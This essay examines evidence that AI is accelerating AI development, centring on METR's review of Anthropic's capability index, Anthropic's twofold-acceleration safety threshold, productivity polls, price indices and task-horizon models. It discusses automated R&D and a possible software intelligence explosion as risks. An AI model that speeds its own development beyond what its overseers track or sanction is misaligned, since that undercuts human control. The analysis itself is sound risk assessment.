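The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to a summary of Epoch AI's work. Few data connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. The set of tests also changes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, quotes Anthropic as using 11 tests for Opus 4.8's score, compared with 25 for earlier models.

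METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At that earlier rate, the past year's gain would have taken roughly two years.

Unreleased models matter because the new trend covers only a year, so its slope depends heavily on the last few points. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

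The internal models also help rule out the simplest alternative, which is that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. They continued to improve too quickly for that. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks one could argue for the single jump if one looked only at released models.

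A jump could still explain part of the increase. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the scores well. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord allows for the jump and gets a line only 1.4 times as steep. If the index rose 29 points in the year, about 21 points would come from steady progress and eight from the jump on Ord's reading. Progress would then slow again unless Anthropic made another such leap in size.

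METR's own variations on the calculation gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*:

| Reading of the scores | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 document, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Allowance for the jump at Mythos (Ord) | 1.4 |
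| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The last row could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than other companies' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed about the answer. The published scores are good evidence of some acceleration, but they fit a speedup of 1.4 times nearly as well as one of 2. METR's case for the higher figure relies on evidence that outsiders can't see.

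### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the reasoning about causes and bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said Anthropic removed the information because it was commercially sensitive and might have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

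METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it uses for training. It tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore have multiplied the rate of progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

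The timing is consistent with Claude contributing to the acceleration, which began in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that people could try ten ideas on Claude and see which worked, and had found promising directions that way. But Anthropic was also changing its training methods, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

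One of those causes, a change in training, may be sufficient on its own. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 90%, came with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet, so Anthropic's could have come from the same change in training, made a year later.

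Rodriguez responds that a breakthrough or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is unconvincing for reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress stayed at its higher rate after 2024, so a change of training method can evidently affect progress for more than a year.

Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a laboratory also spends money on experiments, data and staff. It leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI, although Imas and Garicano don't settle how much.

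The 80% estimate could still be right. METR saw data on individual areas of research that would help separate these causes, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. But readers of the public version can't judge the estimate for themselves, and it deserves less confidence than the finding that progress sped up.

### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

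Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing of those questions. People also tend to misjudge such gains, as METR's first trial with programmers found.

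Still, a twelvefold gain for researchers would be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra explains this in three steps. First, better models come from two sources, better software (such as training methods) and more training compute. If the growth of compute stays the same, software has to speed up by more than two to double the total. With s as the share of earlier progress that came from software:

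required speed-up of software = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ s

Software has to advance three times as fast if it supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Second, researchers need computers to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more computers. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that software progress depends on the square root of each. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

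Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement then takes more work, so the extra labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary factor is about 10 after a year of faster progress, close to what the staff report.

The first two steps can be repeated for other estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that AI caused all of it and that software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress:

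| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up of software | Required increase in labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 times |

The required labour varies more than tenfold across METR's plausible range, so its agreement with the Slack polls is weak evidence. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, researchers may be getting about three times as much done. The square-root rule is also an assumption, and if experiments depend more on computing than on people, doubling the rate of progress would take even more labour than Cotra calculates.

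A factor of ten, in Cotra's sense, means each researcher gets as much done as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. That is more than ten assistants would provide, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person. A true factor of 12 would add 11 work-years per researcher per year, so ten researchers would add more than a century of work each year. With a factor of 3, adding a century would take 50 researchers. Anthropic surely has more than that, so it could be adding a century of work a year even if progress has sped up by only 1.4 times.

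A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller gain. In it, 101 people in research said what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of the team with agents is worth the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Someone who worked 12 times as fast with agents should be willing to give up 11 out of 12 colleagues.

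The comparison is inexact because losing a colleague also means losing what they know, and researchers without frontier agents might still have had older ones, so the survey probably understates the gain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This suggests that nearly all of them valued the model more than one extra engineer, but it doesn't show that the model is worth eleven.

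### Measures of code and research

The laboratories also publish records of what AI does, which don't rely on people's own sense of how productive they are. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but a share of code doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code.

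Anthropic also measures the share of research work that Claude "leads", which it put at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Rodriguez describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure depends on the models' ratings.

If people continue to lead as much work as before, and Claude's 26% is extra work that takes no human time, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times what people lead alone. Most of a twelvefold gain, or even a threefold one, would therefore have to come from AI helping with the work that people lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

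Anthropic's most dramatic number comes from a test in which a model has to make AI training code run faster. The best speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year, doubling roughly every three months. But the speed-up measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much human work went into it. A few good changes can make a program with obvious inefficiencies many times faster. On the NanoGPT code, which experts had already refined, Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of only about 1.5%.

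OpenAI's records show that AI agents succeed much more often at some tasks than at others. By October, their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 35% for launching training runs. It was 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks with low success rates limit how fast the whole process can go, because even if monitoring took no time, a researcher would still have to get the training run started.

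People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

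OpenAI warned in September that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of activity, because of the many possible bottlenecks. Its capability figures fit that warning. Agents' running time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, but OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch's frontier trend has since late 2024. This is weak evidence that the agents have had little effect, because the two indices differ somewhat and extra research takes time to reach a finished model. Still, it makes it less likely that other laboratories have doubled their pace.

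Naam read the first release of OpenAI's success rates, which ran from January to July, as showing flat performance on real research tasks. The November data no longer support that reading, and he now argues that OpenAI's progress is far slower than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. His objection and METR's result can both be true, because the AECI mostly contains tasks that are easy to check, and messier research could be improving more slowly than the index.

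The index may also miss some progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores aren't rising much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Two years in one, and a hundred

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration of progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

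The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the margin of error, so the two versions gave quite different impressions of nearly the same estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Opus 5.5.

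On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

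McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

If METR is right, Anthropic makes two years of progress every year. To make a century of progress in a year, it would have to make two years of progress in about a week. Rodriguez imagines that time shrinking to six months, then three months, then six weeks, but even six weeks would mean only about 17 years of progress per year.

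Cotra's first two steps suggest roughly how much labour this would take. If training compute kept growing as before, software would have to advance 150 to 200 times as fast as it used to. That would require 22,000 to 40,000 times the original research labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, compared with the factor of about 10 she infers today. So simple a formula is unreliable that far from the data, and a laboratory with much better AI might also need fewer experiments. But the formula explains how a company could add centuries of labour every year and still make far less than a century of progress.

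The comparison also depends on a century of this kind of progress being a meaningful quantity. METR's baseline is the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. Projecting that pace over a hundred years covers a period 63 times as long, and the best models will have reached the top scores on the tests long before then.

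## Prices, spending and economic accounts

Statistical agencies measure the output of most industries by adding up what buyers spend and correcting for changes in price, without timing anyone's work. If spending on bread rises 10% and bread costs 4% more, bakers have produced about 6% more bread. The same method can measure AI output, but only if we know how the price of AI has changed. Published estimates of the annual fall in price range from less than twofold to 900-fold.

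### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, apply the method to the whole United States. They count two activities as AI production: running finished models for users (inference) and making models, which includes training runs, experiments and generating artificial training data. They treat making models as investment, because a finished model goes on producing output, much as a machine does.

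Nobody publishes total spending on inference or on making models, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity. They use the projected power use of AI data centres, each chip's power draw and the mix of chips to calculate how many hours each type runs, then multiply those hours by a rental price. Data on how companies divide their chips are very scarce, so they assume that half the computing goes to inference and half to making models.

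| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Raw computing, in H100-equivalents | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in raw computing | – | 212% | 214% |

Raw computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more per dollar. The estimate of spending growth for 2024 is probably somewhat too high, because the method holds each chip's rental price constant, while H100 rents were falling. A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales shows spending growing faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, though the two estimates for 2024 are far apart.

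### Adjusting for quality

For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier over time. On average, the price per token within a tier falls 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the number of answers a dollar buys grows about 16-fold (35 ÷ 2.2).

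For making models, they use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by roughly two thirds a year. That makes each unit of computing worth about 2.8 times as much as the year before. The figures for 2024 are then:

inference: 2.45 (spending) × 16 ≈ 39 times

making models: 3.12 (raw computing) × 2.83 ≈ 8.8 times

total: (39 + 8.8) ÷ 2 ≈ 24 times

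This is growth of 2,290%, and the figure for 2025 is 2,271%. The widely quoted "over 2,000%" means growth by a factor of at least 21 a year. Raw computing accounts for a factor of about 3.1, which leaves a factor of about 7 for quality, or 7.6 with the exact figures. *Where is AI in GDP statistics* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) also names better algorithms as the largest cause of growth.

The total depends on the averaging method. A simple average gives a lot of weight to the faster-growing part. A Fisher index, the standard formula used elsewhere in the paper, would give a factor of about 18.5, which is less than 2,000% growth. The paper also applies the same quality factors in both years, so the growth rates for 2024 and 2025 are bound to be similar and can't show whether quality itself improves exponentially.

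### Why this is not growth in work-years

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", treating the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the rest of the country. For 2025 they add $109.6 billion of model-making to $164.4 billion of AI services and subtract $23.2 billion for electricity and labour, which gives about $250 billion. Valuing the same output at 2023 prices gives $31.2 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The calculation follows the normal rules for a quantity index, but those rules work badly when prices fall this fast.

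Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on AI in each of two years. Its model does 100 hours of acceptable work in the first year, and a newer model does 150 hours in the second. If a model as good as the old one costs a sixteenth as much by then, output measured with a price index of this kind rises 16-fold, while human-equivalent hours rise by half. The firm could have bought 1,600 hours of work at the old quality, but it didn't have 1,600 hours of suitable tasks.

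Longer reasoning can also use up the savings from cheaper tokens. The adjustment of 2.2 comes from answers to benchmark questions. If a user moves from short answers to agents that need ten times as many tokens per job, the yearly gain falls from 16 times to 3.5 times. Half the spending goes on making models, which do no work for customers until later.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and say their figures measure AI's potential. The estimate is useful as a measure of potential, particularly the spending and computing figures, which need no quality adjustment.

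### The cost of a fixed result and of the best result

A better price measure would include all the tokens a model needs to finish a task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time, then estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The table covers only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

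| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is the most relevant to paid work, but it is also the weakest because it relies on 13 data points and its interval includes no improvement. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year instead of 16, Korinek and McKelvey's total would grow by a factor of 11 to 17 a year.

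Older estimates of the price decline are higher. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For matching GPT-4 on science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. These figures don't account for the extra tokens that newer models use, and they include the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

At the same time, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while tokens of a given quality get cheaper. If those tokens become ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score requires a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before. Higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress on science questions, and a much smaller share on mathematics and software.

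Which trend matters depends on the task. A firm that sorts invoices can get the same quality each year for a fifth or a tenth of the previous year's price, but a firm that needs the newest model may see its costs rise, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that these higher costs may not last, because the price of any given ability soon falls. That is right for a fixed set of tasks, but buyers who keep moving to harder tasks will keep paying frontier prices.

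A higher bill is also reasonable if the model did more work. Redwood Research allows for this with an "affordable" time horizon, which is the usual 50% horizon except that a success counts only if it costs no more than a set fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. This is closer to a measure of work than a benchmark price is, because it compares the AI's cost with the cost of a person's time.

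### Can a price index for AI be reliable?

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds the kind of index that a statistical agency might use. It covers 21,024 posted prices and uses the model

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Capability is a score calculated from 64 benchmarks, and β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how the price of a fixed capability changes. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their capability gains were worth 0.58 a year, so the adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. A dollar therefore bought 1.7 times as much each year as the year before, compared with 35 times in Korinek and McKelvey's token index.

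Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Zhu gives every listing the same weight, while Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier. Zhu also had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025, and the usage-weighted price fell about 21-fold in a year. Buyers evidently moved towards cheap, capable models, a shift that an unweighted average doesn't capture. This result covers only one marketplace and one year, so it doesn't show that the higher figure is right for AI as a whole.

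The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

The index also depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the index's estimated yearly fall shrank to between 0.34 and 0.38 in logs, depending on the statistical method. Most of the intervals around these estimates include zero.

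For measuring work, the price of a completed task would be more useful than the price of a token. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a result for this, but the version of November 2026 withdraws it. The new estimates change sign with the months they cover and the length of the window in the calculation:

| Months covered | Method | Change in price per task, per year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
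| April 2025 to July 2026 | one fit for all months | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 7-month windows | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | 13-month windows | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The main problem is that Zhu's token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but his data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and can't be used to test the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence on the cost of a finished result because they have token counts for each model on each benchmark, although clients would rarely pay for a benchmark answer.

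### What customers pay

Revenue at least shows that somebody wanted the output. Anthropic's stock-market filings give the most detailed recent figures. In the table, the figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and those for the last two quarters come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The other two were calculated by subtraction from the totals for longer periods in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and the ABC Color article.

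| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in 2025 and about 12-fold again in the year to the third quarter of 2026, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. Growth over those two years looks exponential, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it has slowed. The latest quarter added $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion in the quarter before, whereas exponential growth would add more each quarter. The slow quarter could be due to chance or a shortage of chips.

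Korinek and McKelvey's spending and computing series also grew at steady rates, with spending doubling about every nine months and computing about every seven. Both series are weak evidence of an exponential because each has only two yearly growth rates and starts from a projection. One company's revenue is also weak evidence about the industry, since it grows when customers switch from a rival.

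Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950. Existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. These figures are a better measure of growth in use than the share of firms using AI, which counts a firm that spends $100 the same as one that spends $10 million and can't exceed 100%.

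Converting revenue into work requires knowing what customers pay per human-equivalent hour. At $150 an hour, the cost of an engineer, Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the latest quarter would buy 57,000 work-years. At 3% of that price, Redwood Research's rough figure for AI's relative cost on software tasks, it would buy 1.9 million. Neither is a good estimate of the work Anthropic's models did, but the 33-fold difference shows how much the result depends on the assumed price.

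Revenue therefore understates growth in work when the price of an hour's work falls. It also leaves out free use and the work AI companies do with their own models. For example, no customer paid for Claude's contributions to Anthropic's code, which by September were more than 90% of the total.

Revenue can also overstate the work, because customers pay for failed attempts and experiments and use their own staff's time to check the results. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Revenue per dollar of that spending had tripled. More efficient models could explain the increase, but so could higher profit margins, which would not add any work.

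### What the economy records

National statistics show little of this growth. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This improvement began well before AI tools were in wide use, so AI can't have caused all of it. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives productivity growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, figures that do not suggest an acceleration.

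These statistics could not detect a century of work, because 100 work-years is less than a millionth of what the United States' roughly 160 million workers do in a year. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at a yearly rate of 1.4%, which the bureau later revised to 2.1%. The revision raised measured output by about as much as 280,000 extra workers would, or 2,800 centuries of work a year.

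The statistics are more informative about very large claims. If AI had added several million work-years of paid output in the United States over the past year, productivity growth should have risen by at least two percentage points, unless something else pulled it down. The estimates of capacity equal to millions of digital workers therefore probably don't describe work that American firms have sold.

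Official statistics may miss some of AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that national accounts spread AI across categories such as software, research and computer equipment. Data centres also sell many of their services to other businesses, and those services count towards GDP only through what the businesses then sell. Official price indices can also miss improvements in quality. The US consumer price index for software compares each product with itself over time, and Zhu finds that this approach would miss 86% of the fall in AI prices measured by his main method.

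Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI quality gains they measure would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of them had passed into final products. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasuring AI has changed the headline growth figures much so far. Computer chip output also grew enormously for decades, but prices fell nearly as fast, so the industry's share of the economy stayed small.

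They think AI could eventually break this pattern, because it may replace workers, whereas chips and the internet made them more productive. Buyers now compare the price of AI with the price of last year's model, but they would then compare it with a wage. The price might fall more slowly, and spending on AI would become a much better guide to how many work-years it delivers.

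## Models that turn tasks and capacity into total work

Prices and national accounts don't count finished tasks. Another approach is to estimate total work from how many tasks an AI system attempts, how often it succeeds, how much computing power it has and how much work people still have to do.

### A century of work in 16-hour tasks

To do 100 work-years of work (200,000 hours) in one year, a system with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would have to complete 12,500 tasks of that length. At a 50% success rate, it would need 25,000 attempts, or about 68 a day. If people check every attempt, and each check takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the task, checking takes 40,000 hours, or 20 work-years. The net output is then 80 work-years.

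If p is the success rate and c is the checking time as a share of the human time for the task, then:

net output = gross output × (1 − c/p)

The net gain disappears when c equals p. At a 50% success rate, this happens when people spend eight hours checking each 16-hour task. The table shows the net work-years that remain from 100 gross work-years:

| Checking time, as a share of human time | 80% success | 50% success | 20% success | 10% success |
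| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 94 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| 10% | 88 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 69 | 50 | −25 | −150 |
| 50% | 38 | 0 | −150 | −400 |

Assuming that checking takes a tenth of the human time is optimistic. GDPval's experts needed about 27%, and at GPT-5's win rate only 31 of the 100 work-years would remain.

People also have to write instructions, which makes very short tasks inefficient. Suppose each attempt needs half an hour of instructions as well as the 10% for checking, and the success rate falls with task length as in Ord's constant-failure model. Then 100 gross work-years leave 62 net work-years if the firm assigns two-hour tasks, 77 with eight-hour tasks, 74 with 16-hour tasks and 54 with 32-hour tasks. The best task length is about half the horizon, though lengths from four to 16 hours work almost as well.

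Making 68 attempts a day would use only a tiny fraction of a large AI company's computing power, so computing power is not the constraint here. Finding enough tasks may be harder. If the system fails at the same tasks however often it tries, the firm needs 25,000 different tasks, or 200 work-years of suitable work, and people still have to do half of that work.

The calculation also treats the tasks as independent. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected, and that goals may change during a project. A change of goal could make hundreds of accepted results useless at once.

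### How much more work a longer horizon covers

Doubling the horizon doesn't generally double the amount of work within reach. The effect depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates from METR's tasks. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto law, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than h falls by the same factor each time h doubles. Above four hours:

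share of hours beyond h = share beyond 4 hours × (h/4)^(−k)

The tail index k measures how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon brings 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining hours within reach. His estimates range from 0.52, when he fits only tasks of an hour or longer in the same data, to 1.87, when he uses the jobs in METR's first trial with open-source programmers.

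In METR's data, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. The next table starts from that figure and shows the share of all hours in tasks no longer than the horizon:

| Horizon | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 48% | 70% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| 32 hours | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| 64 hours | 82% | 98% | over 99% |

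With k at 1.31, going from four to eight hours makes 2.7 times as much work reachable, but going from 16 to 32 hours adds only 8%. To leave just 1% of hours out of reach, the horizon would have to be about 107 hours. That rises to 15,700 hours, nearly eight work-years, if k is 0.52. (These are also generous figures for what AI could deliver, since a system fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon.)

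The estimate of k is weak because only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5 hours. This sample makes longer tasks look rarer than they probably are.

Tadepalli's other estimates suggest that this problem is real. Counting tasks instead of hours gives an index of 1.74. If the number of tasks longer than h falls as h^(−1.74), the hours in them should fall as h^(1 − 1.74), because longer tasks contain more hours each. Doubling the horizon would then remove only 40% of the remaining hours. Under an exact Pareto law, the two methods would agree.

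They also behave differently when the index is 1 or less. If k describes hours, a low value only slows progress. At 0.52, for example, a doubling removes 30% of the remaining work. But if the index describes the number of tasks, a value of 1 or less makes the total hours infinite, so the share within reach is undefined. Tadepalli's counts give an index of 0.96 when he starts from two hours and 0.76 when he starts from one. Real work must have some longest task, so the total is finite, but most of it could still be in a few enormous projects.

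Task lengths may have a longer tail in professional work outside software. Tadepalli calculates a count-based index of 1.34 from two published figures for GDPval, an upper quartile of eight hours and a longest task of 605 hours. By the same conversion, doubling the horizon would remove only 21% of the remaining hours. Two points are very little evidence, but GDPval covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite, which was not meant to represent how people spend their working time.

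### Adding more AI workers

Tadepalli uses k in a model of AI research. He asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips or researchers, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. In his model, AI research can grow through "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency", how much work each chip does on those tasks. Better efficiency has the same effect as adding digital workers.

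The total also depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and higher values allow more flexibility. For a share a of tasks that AI can do, AI labour X and human labour L, the research output is:

[a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

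This applies while AI labour is plentiful enough for people to leave those tasks to AI. Otherwise people help with them, and output is simply X + L. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the formula gives these outputs as multiples of what the human staff would produce alone:

| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
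| 100 times | 5.5 | 33 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | about 2,170 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by just over a quarter. If AI labour is only ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 80% to 95% increases output by only about a tenth. A count of digital workers can therefore greatly overstate the total work done when AI can't do some of the tasks.

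For an explosion, both sources of growth have to improve fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, each of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

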